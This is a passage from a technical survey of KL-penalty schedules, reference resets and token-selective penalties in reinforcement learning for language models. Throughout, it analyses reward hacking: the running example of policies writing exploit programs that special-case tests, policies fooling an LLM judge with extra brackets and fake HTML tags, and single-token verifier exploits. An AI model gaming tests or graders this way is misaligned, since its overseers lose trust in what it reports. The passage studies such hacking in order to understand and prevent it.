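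$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

The KL coefficient rises when the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is above a target and falls when it is below. Each update changes the coefficient by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. One target was 8 nats for 24-token continuations.

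Such a controller can react too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with an adaptive coefficient that started at 0.05 gained reward, then lost some of it because the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. *Pixelis* (2026), a method for visual reasoning, uses a faster controller that also responds to the accumulated error and its rate of change. Its target is 0.15 nats per token, with an allowed range of 0.10 to 0.20, and it can set $\beta$ anywhere from 0.001 to 100. This is a loose limit for long responses, since the target adds up to 150 nats over 1,000 tokens.

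Another weakness of a target distance is that the controller keeps lowering $\beta$ if the policy stops moving below the target because it has nothing useful left to learn. In the running programming example, where an exploit earns slightly more than a correct program, the best policy writes the exploit 8% of the time at a distance of 1.46 nats and 33% of the time at 2 nats. The extra distance comes mostly from replacing correct programs with exploits. With a target above 4.6 nats, the distance at which the policy writes only exploits, the controller would never stop lowering $\beta$.

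Other schedules lower $\beta$ on a fixed timetable. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which trains a model to assign diagnosis-related codes to hospital cases, uses a cosine curve over $T$ steps:

$$\beta_t=\frac{\beta_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right).$$

Lowering the KL coefficient $\beta$ over time is meant to keep training stable at first and then leave more room for exploration. In *ReToolSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) lowered $\beta$ in two steps, from 0.005 to 0.001 and then to zero, while training the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 to write database queries with the help of search and test tools. They kept the initial model as the reference and used DAPO's wider upper clip bound throughout. Compared with a run at $\beta=0$ from the start, the schedule gave 2.09% higher accuracy under greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely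 token), and entropy fell more slowly. This is some evidence that a small penalty early in training helps, but testing whether lowering it helps would require a comparison with $\beta$ held at 0.005 or 0.001.

*KDRL* (2025) also lowers its KL coefficient linearly to a floor, but its penalty measures distance from a teacher model. Early in training, that penalty helps the policy learn from a better model, so the schedule provides little evidence about how long a policy should stay near its initial model.

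### Dropping the penalty after the first stage

A developer can also remove the penalty all at once. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Ring-Zero* when they trained a trillion-parameter base model. Their first reinforcement learning stage had a KL penalty toward a frozen reference. They then sampled solutions from the resulting policy, kept the shortest correct one for each problem, had the model cut redundant steps, and fine-tuned the original base model on the results. The second stage started from this fine-tuned model and had no penalty, because they thought one would needlessly restrict exploration from such a strong starting point. They changed how the loss averages over tokens at the same time, so we can't tell from the second stage's stability what effect removing the penalty had on its own.

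Skywork, a Chinese developer of open models, ran a more direct test. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with $\beta=0.001$, then continued from that checkpoint with a 16,000-token context, once with the same coefficient and once with zero. With the penalty, the KL divergence from the reference fell rapidly toward zero, and the AIME 2024 score barely improved after that. They set $\beta$ to zero in every training stage of their released models, although this test covered only the second stage.

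The result is surprising because, by the estimates given earlier, a coefficient of 0.001 should barely slow the policy's progress, let alone undo a whole stage of training. The K3 estimator may be part of the explanation here too. If a few tokens with extreme ratios made up most of the logged divergence after the first stage, the penalty would have corrected those tokens first, and the logged value could have collapsed while most of the policy stayed where it was. The scores fit this explanation, since a policy that had really returned to the reference should have lost its first-stage gains, and He and colleagues at Skywork describe scores that stalled rather than fell. If so, something else must have caused the stall. The comparison also lacks a third run, with the reference reset to the first-stage checkpoint, which would have shown whether the problem was the penalty itself or only the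 choice of reference.

The Skywork report also describes how the KL penalty's share of the gradient can grow when $\beta$ is constant, as the policy learns to solve more prompts. Groups of responses that are all right or all wrong have zero advantages but still contribute to the KL term. The Skywork team prevents this growth by removing such groups from the batch, as DAPO does.

### Schedules that raise the coefficient

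Some developers raise $\beta$ during training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) increases it from 0.001 to 0.01 in a second stage, to keep an already well-trained model from drifting. *MM-Eureka* (2025), which trains a model to reason about images and text, omits the KL penalty in its first stage to speed up training and adds it in the second for stability. Without the penalty, the ratio between the policy's probabilities and the rollout policy's fluctuated sharply as the second stage began to collapse. *OThink-MR1* (2025), also for images and text, starts with a small coefficient to avoid restricting exploration, then gradually raises it to prevent drastic changes later.

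This is the opposite of the argument for cosine decay, which is that runs are likely to be unstable early and should explore more late. Developers probably choose based on the failure they see, adding a penalty after a late collapse and removing it after a late plateau. Neither argument establishes a general rule about when a reasoning run needs the penalty.

### The ideal end point depends only on the final coefficient

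With a frozen reference, each positive $\beta$ has exactly one optimum, the exponential tilt of the initial model. This optimum does not depend on earlier coefficients, so a run that ends at $\beta=0.1$ and has time to converge has the same ideal end point whether it started at 1 or at 0.001. A schedule is therefore reversible, since raising $\beta$ again moves the optimum back toward the initial model. With resets, every completed stage adds its own $1/\beta$ to the exponent, and raising $\beta$ afterward only holds the policy closer to the latest reference.

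As $\beta$ approaches zero, the tilt approaches the initial model restricted to the responses with the highest reward, because any gap in reward then shifts the odds without limit. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* analyses this limit using the gap between the highest and second-highest rewards. If $m$ is the initial probability of a response with the highest reward and $\Delta$ is that gap, the odds of getting anything else are at most

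$$\frac{1-m}{m}\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}.$$

In the programming example, only the exploit has the highest reward, so $m=0.01$ and $\Delta=0.1$. The bound is about 13 at $\beta=0.05$ and 0.0045 at $\beta=0.01$. A schedule that lowers $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.01 moves the optimal policy from mostly writing correct programs to almost always writing exploits.

With 0/1 rewards, the highest-reward responses are those that pass. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning with such rewards pulls a model toward its own distribution of successful reasoning. That is right for a small positive $\beta$ but not for $\beta=0$. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that without a KL term, this distribution is only one of many optima, because any policy that always passes earns the same reward. If the exploit in the example earned exactly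 1, the optimum for a tiny positive $\beta$ would be the mixture of 95% correct programs and 5% exploits. At $\beta=0$, every mixture would be optimal, including one with only exploits. Both the cosine schedule and Kakkar's schedule end at exactly zero, so they lose this protection at the end of the run. A small positive floor would keep it, at least in principle.

The policy also needs time to follow a falling coefficient. In the small model of a training stage used earlier, the policy approaches its optimum at a rate proportional to $\beta$, so it always lags behind if $\beta$ decays to zero within the run. The choice of schedule then makes little difference to the reward. In the earlier example, a constant $\beta$ of 0.001 reduced a 5-nat rise in the log odds of a right answer by about 0.0125 nats, and a cosine decay from the same value would reduce it by about 0.004 nats. If schedules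 matter at such small coefficients, it is probably because they affect stability, or drift among responses with equal rewards.

At larger coefficients, the right final value depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with six fixed coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3. On the PantryPlan task, $\beta=0.3$ kept correct solutions about as varied as the initial model's (0.93 against 0.91 on the paper's diversity score), and the policy solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. With the same coefficient, it solved only 20.7% on another task, MathIR. A method that trained on stored correct solutions, without a KL penalty, reached 79.7% on PantryPlan and 81.6% on MathIR.

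### Resets against the matching schedule

The rule derived for NVIDIA's resets implies that $i$ completed stages at coefficient $\beta$ have the same ideal end point as one run at $\beta/i$ with the initial model as the reference. Ackermann and colleagues compared these two approaches experimentally. One run reset the reference model at the start of each stage and kept $\beta$ constant, while the other kept the initial model as the reference and used $\beta/i$ in stage $i$. If only the looser penalty mattered, the two runs should perform alike.

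Ackermann and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, a task in which they could measure reward hacking. They used an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It compared pairs of summaries written by the initial model, and a second reward model, the proxy, learned to predict its choices from 278,496 such pairs. The policy trained only against the proxy, while the gold model scored the results. A rising proxy score with a falling gold score therefore indicates hacking. NVIDIA had reset its reference model when progress stalled, whereas Ackermann and colleagues reset theirs every 200 gradient steps because they wanted training to continue past the plateau.

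With Pythia 1B, a small open model, the falling coefficient clearly beat a fixed one but did not match resets. A smaller fixed coefficient did not match resets either. In one comparison, Ackermann and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.3 with resets and 0.06 without, which should lead to the same optimum after five stages. At step 1,200 the proxy scores were similar, but the gold score was significantly higher with resets. Six stages had ended by then, so the optima were not exactly the same, but the difference seems too small to explain the gap in gold scores.

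The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model rated above a reference summary. It does not include results for the falling coefficient, which were published only as a curve for Pythia 1B.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| GRPO, frozen reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO, resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

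Resets added 8 to 16 points for three models and nothing for the fourth. TR-DPO's moving reference changed DPO's results by less than two points in either direction. Oddly, the 1B Pythia model finished ahead of the 2.8B one with resets, though it was well behind without them. Differences of a few points between single runs may not mean much here.

Resets did no better than a plain KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, with GPT-4.1-Nano as the judge. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a win rate of 17.4% with resets and 16.9% with the plain penalty. The corresponding rates were 27.1% and 27.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, and 49.2% and 52.8% at 3 billion. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the procedure at 1.5 billion parameters with two more initial models and reward models. Resets had the higher win rate in one of the three runs and the lower in the other two.

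Short training may explain some of this. The run with the largest model lasted at most 500 steps, which allows only two resets at the usual interval. The lowest coefficient tested with resets was 0.2, so the effective coefficient would still have been at least 0.067 in the third stage. The plain penalty was tested at 0.05 and 0.1. Early stopping could have ended the reset run before its penalty had weakened enough.

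Ackermann and colleagues did not compare resets with schedules on any reasoning task. Their summaries were at most 106 tokens long, a learned model supplied the reward, and the coefficients in the reset runs on summarisation were 2,000 to 4,000 times NVIDIA's 0.0001. The earlier estimates show that neither a reset nor a lower coefficient should change the reward much at NVIDIA's value. We therefore can't tell from these strongly penalised runs whether resets helped ProRL.

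### The flatness explanation

Ackermann and colleagues explain the advantage of resets by where the policy settles during a long stage. Their argument has four steps.

1. After the reward levels off, noisy gradient descent continues to drift toward regions where the gradient is short.
2. A short gradient indicates a flat region, in which small changes to the weights hardly change the reward.
3. If the reward is flat in the weights, it is also flat in the responses, so slightly different responses earn similar rewards.
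4. The true reward changes gradually between similar responses. A proxy that jumps between two such responses must therefore be wrong about at least one of them, and flat regions contain fewer of these jumps.

The next stage then starts in a region where the proxy is more accurate, and the new reference keeps the policy near it.

The fourth step has a precise form. Consider pairs of similar responses whose true rewards can differ by at most $b$. Let $P$ be the probability that two sampled responses form such a pair while their proxy rewards differ by more than $a$, where $a>b$. The proxy's loss at predicting preferences then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

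$$2\big(\sigma(a)-\sigma(b)\big)^2P,$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. With $a=2$, $b=0.5$ and $P=0.1$, the extra loss is at least 0.013, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing at random. The inequality works in one direction only. Many sharp jumps imply an inaccurate proxy, but few jumps do not imply an accurate one.

The third step is the hardest to apply to language models because its proof assumes continuous responses, Gaussian noise of fixed size and a smooth proxy reward. The fourth step requires a measure of distance under which similar responses have similar true rewards. This is plausible for summaries, but much less so for mathematics, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward in reasoning may violate this assumption.

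They support the explanation with measurements from a Pythia 1B run. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, as did the largest loss of reward under 32 random changes to the weights and the proxy's error on the policy's current summaries, measured against the gold model. The theory predicts this pattern, but all these quantities changed together during a stage, so their correlation can't show that flatness made the proxy more accurate. The proxy's loss also depends on how different the sampled summaries are, because clear differences in quality are easier to detect.

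The schedule also held its coefficient constant within each stage, so its policy had time to settle too. If flatness came from long stages alone, the schedule should have gained as much as resets did. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the new reference, which holds the policy near the good region found in the previous stage. They may be right, but then the position of the reference matters as much as flatness.

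They also found that longer stages gave a better trade-off between gold score and distance from the initial model. But all those runs lasted 1,500 steps, so runs with longer stages had fewer of them. A run completes seven stages of 200 steps but only three of 400. If $\beta$ was the same in both, the run with longer stages also had a stronger effective penalty, which could produce a similar improvement.

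### The estimator may also separate the two

As noted for NVIDIA's run, the $\beta/i$ rule fails when K3's gradient follows the forward KL. It may also fail here, because Ackermann and colleagues put the TRL library's standard KL estimate in the loss and made only one update per batch. If that estimate was K3, resets and the matching schedule had different optima.

The programming example shows how large the difference can be. The table compares five stages at $\beta=0.5$ with one run at $\beta=0.1$, treating each kind of program as a single token.

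| Penalty | Correct | Exploit | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, either method | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.000 |
| Forward KL, five stages with resets | 0.735 | 0.260 | 0.005 |
| Forward KL, initial model as reference, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.187 | 0.740 | 0.073 |

Under the forward KL, both methods reach an average reward of about 1.0, but the policy with resets writes a correct program nearly four times as often. With this penalty, a small coefficient strongly favours even a rare high-reward response, while a larger coefficient applied repeatedly favours it more gradually.

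This resembles the summarisation result, where proxy scores were similar but the gold score was much better with resets. The similarity is far from proof, because real summaries have many tokens and a continuous range of rewards. An easy way to test whether the estimator explains the difference would be to repeat Ackermann's comparison with K2, or with K3 and the probability-ratio correction, both of which follow the reverse KL. If resets still beat the schedule, the estimator does not explain their advantage.

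### Gradient regularisation in place of the penalty

If flat regions are what matters, training can seek them directly with gradient regularisation, the gradient penalty mentioned earlier. It maximises

$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Computing the gradient of the second term exactly would be expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues approximate it. They compute the ordinary gradient, move the weights a small distance along it, and compute the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows how to make the gradient shorter. They then restore the weights and apply the combined update. On their MATH runs, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

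Their reasoning experiments compare this method with a KL penalty and with no regularisation. The table shows test accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for two sizes of Qwen2.5. A rule checked the answers in one setting, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with the correct answer in its prompt judged them in the other.

| Training | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
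|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The 0.5B figures are averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 3.8 points.

The KL penalty's effect depended heavily on the reward. With the rule-based reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was useless without the penalty but worked with it. In the judge runs without regularisation, policies learned to write extra brackets and made-up HTML tags that caused the judge to misgrade their answers. This fits the original case for the penalty well, because the penalty helped most with the reward that the policy could exploit.

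The KL penalty probably prevented the hacking by slowing the policy enough that the run ended before the exploit took over. If so, a much longer run might have failed too. The penalty also limits how much the policy can amplify an exploit, but that limit was probably too loose to prevent the hacking. With a coefficient of 0.05, an exploit that scored 0.5 more than an honest answer on the judge's scale of 0 to 2 could still have its odds relative to that answer multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

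Two choices make the comparison less fair to the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues took its coefficient from their earlier experiments instead of tuning it for these tasks. The value was conservative, 50 times the 0.001 that Zhang and Ba used for reasoning, and a weaker penalty might have avoided the 8-point loss. Ackermann and colleagues also used a higher learning rate with gradient regularisation, after finding that the higher rate helped that method.

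The rule-based reward gave up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for format, including separate points for matching the template with and without exact whitespace. Without regularisation, the policy mainly optimised format, while gradient regularisation improved accuracy but slightly lowered the format score. Much of the problem may come from the weights, which gave a perfectly formatted wrong answer a higher reward than a badly formatted right one.

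On MATH, a harder set, the reward depended mostly on correctness. Accuracy for the 1.5B model rose from 46.3% to 54.8% without regularisation and to 57.6% with it. The difference was clearest on the hardest fifth of the questions, where accuracy between steps 250 and 1,000 fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without regularisation and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. Ackermann and colleagues call the decline a form of reward hacking, although a policy that improves on easy problems at the expense of hard ones isn't necessarily exploiting an error in the reward. They did not test a KL penalty on this set, so the result doesn't show whether one would have prevented the decline.

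With learned rewards, the evidence for gradient regularisation is mixed. It had the best win rate at all three model sizes on AlpacaFarm, including 59.2% at 3B parameters. But in a repeat of the 1.5B experiment, resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model, at 42.4% against 40.2%. On the Reddit summaries, the best published figure for gradient regularisation with Pythia 1B is 58.4%, from a single-seed test of its implementation. If that is a win rate measured the same way as the others, it is below both the 62.2% for a plain KL penalty and the 78.1% for resets.

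## Applying the KL penalty to selected tokens only

Lowering the KL coefficient weakens the penalty at every token of a response. Several methods instead weaken it at some tokens and maintain or strengthen it at others. This is attractive because the choice of token matters much more at some positions in a reasoning trace than at others. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position and found that it was low at a large share of positions, where the next token is almost certain. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%, for example, has an entropy of 0.06 nats, compared with 0.67 nats for probabilities of 60% and 40%.

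A token can have high entropy without marking an important decision. Common words such as "the" and "of" dominate the low-entropy tokens, but Cao and colleagues also found function words among the high-entropy ones, where the entropy may only reflect a choice between phrasings.

A uniform KL penalty is zero at tokens where the policy and the reference model still agree, so it penalizes only the tokens where training has changed the policy, including changes the policy needed in order to improve. Most selective methods try to exempt those needed changes while still measuring distance from the reference model, so they affect which policy a run can end with. KL-Cov (2025) measures distance from the rollout policy instead, and affects only how fast the policy changes at the selected tokens.

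### A uniform penalty can favour changing only the answer

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, give a separate reason to treat tokens differently. They studied training without known answers, where a response earns its reward by matching the most common answer in its group. A policy can therefore earn full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. In their runs, accuracy on mathematics problems often rose at first and then fell sharply, until the policy gave the same answer to whole batches of problems.

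According to their lemma, a uniform token-level KL penalty under majority-vote rewards favours concentrating the policy's change on the short answer span. The proof is an informal comparison of penalties. Every token that departs from the reference model adds to the penalty, and the reward depends only on the answer, so changing only the answer tokens incurs a smaller penalty than changing the whole chain of reasoning.

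The penalty is small compared with the reward for agreement, which is 1. Suppose the initial model would answer "1" to some problem with probability 0.01. Always answering "1" gives a KL divergence of $\log 100\approx4.6$ nats on the answer, so the penalty is 0.023 at the coefficient of 0.005 that Ye and colleagues used.

The proof leaves out a step, however, because it counts the tokens whose probabilities change but doesn't account for the size of each change. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so ten changes of a tenth the size add only a tenth as much divergence as one large change. Spreading the change over the reasoning would therefore produce less divergence if reasoning tokens affected the vote as much as answer tokens do. The conclusion depends on the answer tokens deciding the vote directly, which they do under this reward.

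The measurements support applying the penalty to selected tokens only. Under majority voting, the KL divergence on answer tokens rose sharply, while the divergence on reasoning tokens grew much more slowly. Ye and colleagues also report that the collapsed policy had a low average KL divergence, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the collapse.

Their remedy is to remove the reward's gradient from the answer span, so the vote can change the answer only through the reasoning. Their main objective keeps the KL penalty on the answer tokens, but the version in their proofs removes it there too. Without this mask, the full method's average scores fell by 1.0 point for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.5 for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, and the collapse returned. Training was still stable when answer tokens received a quarter of the usual gradient, but accuracy declined slowly at half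 and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

The lemma doesn't apply when responses are checked against known answers, because one fixed answer is wrong for nearly every problem. But the argument about KL divergence still applies to any exploit that takes only a few tokens, such as the single opening brace that could fool the verifier described earlier. Such an exploit adds little KL divergence however long the response is, so a KL penalty summed over thousands of tokens with a small coefficient barely discourages it.

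### Each position gets its own coefficient

To see what selection does to the optimum, suppose a fixed rule assigns a coefficient $\beta(s)$ to each prefix $s$ (the prompt and the tokens written so far). The optimum given earlier for a token-level penalty then holds with $\beta(s)$ in place of $\beta$. If $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after choosing $a$ as the next token, the policy settles at

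$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto p_0(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta(s)}.$$

The KL coefficient $\beta(s)$ acts as a separate temperature at each position. If one token's expected reward is $d$ higher than another's, its odds relative to that token grow by a factor of $e^{d/\beta(s)}$. Where $\beta(s)$ is zero, the policy puts all its probability on the best token, even if that token is only slightly better.

A program of two tokens shows what follows. The first token is an open choice, with initial probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The second is near-certain, with 0.99 and 0.01. As in the running example, a correct program earns 1, an exploit 1.1 and a wrong program 0. There are two places for the exploit to hide:

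- At the near-certain token: the program opens with a sound algorithm (0.6) or a faulty one (0.4), then continues normally (0.99) or special-cases the tests (0.01).
- At the open choice: the program opens honestly (0.6) or by special-casing the tests (0.4), then finishes properly (0.99) or with a bug (0.01).

The table gives the optimum, in percent, with $\beta=0.5$ wherever the penalty applies.

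| Penalised tokens | Near-certain exploit: correct | Near-certain exploit: exploit | Open-choice exploit: correct | Open-choice exploit: exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 89.1 | 1.9 | 55.0 | 44.8 |
| Near-certain only | 98.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| Open choice only | 0.0 | 100.0 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| Neither | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

When the exploit is at the near-certain token, penalising only that token works better than penalising both. The exploit's probability rises from 1% to only 1.2% after the sound algorithm, and to 8.4% after the faulty one. The expected rewards of the two algorithms are then 1.001 and 0.092, so with no penalty on the first token the policy always picks the sound one. Under a uniform penalty, it still picks the faulty one about 10% of the time. This is the best case for penalising selected tokens, because the policy can learn to pick the sound algorithm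 while the exploit stays rare.

The same rule is almost as bad as having no penalty when the initial model is already fairly likely to use an exploit, such as special-casing tests. If the initial model almost never special-cases tests, the penalty applies to the tokens where it can discourage that behavior.

The chain rule for KL divergence shows what remains of the limit on distance:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

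With rewards between 0 and 1, a penalised position adds at most $1/\beta(s)$ nats to the KL divergence at the optimum. An unpenalised position adds $\log(1/p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the initial probability of the token the policy settles on, and no coefficient limits this. If a 10,000-token response has 2,000 unpenalised positions, and the token settled on at each had an initial probability of 0.25, those positions add about 2,800 nats. Raising $\beta$ on the other 8,000 tokens would not reduce this. The inequality of Moya and colleagues, which caps the KL divergence at the reward gained divided by $\beta$, also then covers only the penalised terms.

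The KL penalty preserves the reference model's odds between equally good options only at the positions where it applies. The earlier estimates suggested that a tiny penalty is useful mainly against random drift between equally good phrasings, and the model usually chooses between phrasings at high-entropy positions. A rule that sets the coefficient to zero at those positions therefore removes this protection where it is most useful. Using 0.001 instead of zero would keep most of the model's freedom to change there and some of the protection, though none of the methods below does this.

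### Critical tokens in an addition task

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) used the only rule in this section that stays fixed throughout training. They trained an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to add numbers step by step on a written scratchpad. They first used supervised training on numbers of up to $N$ digits, then reinforcement learning on longer numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum.

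The model's failures on longer numbers usually came from errors on a few tokens, which Vassoyan and colleagues call critical tokens. While copying an eight-digit number, a model pre-trained on numbers of up to seven digits might close the bracket where it should have written a comma and one more digit. An error on a critical token always led to a wrong sum. The model's certainty was also lower on these tokens than on the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference averaged 0.33 for models pre-trained on up to three digits and 0.13 for those pre-trained on up to seven.

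The method multiplies the KL penalty at each token by $J^k$, where $J=(H_{\max}-H)/H_{\max}$ measures the frozen pre-trained model's certainty. Here $H$ is the entropy of that model's next-token distribution, and $H_{\max}$ is the largest value it can take. In the main experiment $k$ is 150, so the penalty nearly disappears at critical tokens, where the pre-trained model is less certain, and stays mostly intact only where that model is almost certain. A certainty of 0.999 keeps 86% of the penalty, while a certainty of 0.87 keeps less than a billionth of it.

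With this weighting, a model pre-trained on seven digits learned eight-digit addition much better than with the standard penalty. The probability of the right choice at critical tokens rose and stayed high, whereas under the standard penalty it kept falling back toward its initial value.

The formula above explains the relapse. The standard penalty had a coefficient of 5, so if the rewards were not rescaled, the odds of choosing the right token could rise by a factor of only $e^{1/5}\approx1.22$, even where that token decided between success and failure. This would take a model that was right half the time to 55%. A uniform coefficient of 0.1 would have allowed a factor of about 22,000. Vassoyan and colleagues report no run with a weaker uniform penalty, so their result shows that a coefficient of 5 is too strong at critical tokens, but not that selecting tokens is the best fix.

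Their test of different exponents is more informative about the other tokens. Over nine random seeds, the weighted penalty did slightly better than the standard one for $k$ from 10 to 500, with wide error margins. It showed signs of instability at 1,000 and did very badly at 10,000. At that setting, even a token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps only 0.005% of its penalty, so little restrained many of the tokens that should have stayed fixed. Anchoring the near-certain tokens therefore seems to have helped, at least in this task.

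Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that a rule based on the initial model's certainty does not account for overconfidence. The penalty is strongest where the initial model is certain, even when that model is wrong.

### SENT and the problem of a moving rule

SENT, a method from Cao and colleagues, applies no KL penalty to high-entropy tokens, a coefficient of 0.5 to low-entropy tokens, and a coefficient of 2 to the few low-entropy tokens that also have a high covariance score (defined below with KL-Cov). The penalty measures divergence from the frozen initial model. In the best setting, the low-entropy group makes up 80% of tokens, and the high-covariance share is 0.02%.

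These coefficients are large for reasoning training, since the GRPO baseline in the same study uses 0.001. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so on a problem that the policy solves half the time, a coefficient of 0.5 acts like 0.25, and an alternative token can become at most $e^4\approx55$ times as likely. This is one of the few settings in reasoning work where the amplification bound is tight enough to rule anything out. Suppose an exploit requires replacing two near-certain tokens in a row, and each replacement starts with a probability of 0.001. The probability of the exploit would rise from one in a million to only about 6 in 100,000. The policy gains almost nothing from making the first replacement more likely while the second remains unlikely.

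SENT uses the current policy to identify low-entropy tokens, so the objective changes as the policy does. Suppose that an alternative token that exploits the reward has an initial probability of 0.001 and earns 1 more than the usual token, and that the effective coefficient is 0.15, as for a problem solved 10% of the time. A fixed penalty would let the exploit rise to 44%. If the penalty applies only while the entropy is below 0.3 nats, it stops restraining the exploit at 8.9%, because the model has become too uncertain at that position. The exploit then rises unpenalised to 91.1%, where the entropy falls below the threshold again and the penalty returns, pulling it back toward 44%. The policy ends up hovering around 91%, which is not the optimum either with the penalty or without it.

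This doesn't happen when the advantage is small. If the alternative earned only 0.1 more, the penalty would hold it at 0.2%, far below the threshold. Cao and colleagues tune the threshold as a share of tokens, so it probably falls as the whole policy grows more certain, which would also move the points at which the penalty switches on and off.

The SENT paper presents the method as a way to preserve exploration and argues that the penalty keeps entropy above some positive minimum. That can hold only where the initial model was less certain than the policy is now. At a token that was near-certain from the start, the penalty pulls the policy toward near-certainty. The only options SENT can add to the policy are ones that the initial model had and training removed.

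### What produced SENT's gains

The method also includes a curriculum that orders problems by how varied the initial model's answers are, starting with the least varied. The ablation for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B separates the effect of the curriculum from that of the token rule. The figures below are averages over the six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | At least one of 16 attempts correct | Average accuracy |
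|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 37.9 |
| GRPO, uniform penalty | 62.4 | 35.4 |
| Curriculum only | 64.9 | 42.1 |
| Penalty on low-entropy tokens | 67.0 | 42.3 |
| The same, stronger at high covariance | 67.0 | 43.3 |
| Curriculum and full token rule | 68.7 | 43.8 |

GRPO left the model less accurate than before training, so it was a weak baseline. The curriculum alone, which doesn't involve the penalty, raised average accuracy by 6.7 points over GRPO. The full token rule alone raised it by 7.9 points, and the two together raised it by 8.4. Since the combined gain is much smaller than the sum of the separate gains, both changes may be fixing the same problem.

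One possible explanation is the cap on response length. Training stopped every response at 2,048 tokens, which is short for a model distilled from long reasoning traces. In evaluation, the GRPO model averaged about 2,530 tokens per response and the SENT model 4,113. Cao and colleagues interpret the longer responses as a sign of deeper exploration. But a strong penalty toward the initial model would also help preserve its long reasoning under a cap that rewards short responses, and a uniform coefficient of 0.5 might do the same. They didn't test a uniform coefficient that high, so the experiments can't show whether selecting tokens helped or the stronger penalty was enough.

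A related baseline removes the reward's gradient from the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy and uses no KL penalty. Its average accuracy over 16 attempts was 42.6%, about the same as with SENT's penalty on low-entropy tokens. A coefficient of 0.5 on a near-certain token may therefore have little more effect than excluding the token from the update. However, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was higher with the penalty, at 67.0% against 64.5%.

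The baselines did better with the larger models. SENT's average accuracy was 3.5 points higher than GRPO's for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 5.0 points higher for Qwen3-14B, though neither comparison separates the effect of the token rule from that of the curriculum. For Qwen3-14B, SENT's two MATH500 scores, 100 and 93.75, are identical to its AMC 2023 scores, which may be a copying error. Without MATH500, the gain is similar, at 5.3 points.

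### Anchoring core tokens to shorten reasoning

In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) also select tokens, but to shorten reasoning. They standardise each token's log probability within its response, so a positive score means the model was more confident than usual for that response. They treat the tokens in the windows of text with the highest total scores as core and the rest as redundant.

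Core tokens always keep the ordinary KL penalty, and redundant tokens keep it as long as the response stays within a length limit $L$. When a correct response of length $T$ exceeds $L$, training removes the KL penalty from its redundant tokens and pushes their probability down, with a weight proportional to $(T-L)/T$. Wrong responses get the standard treatment.

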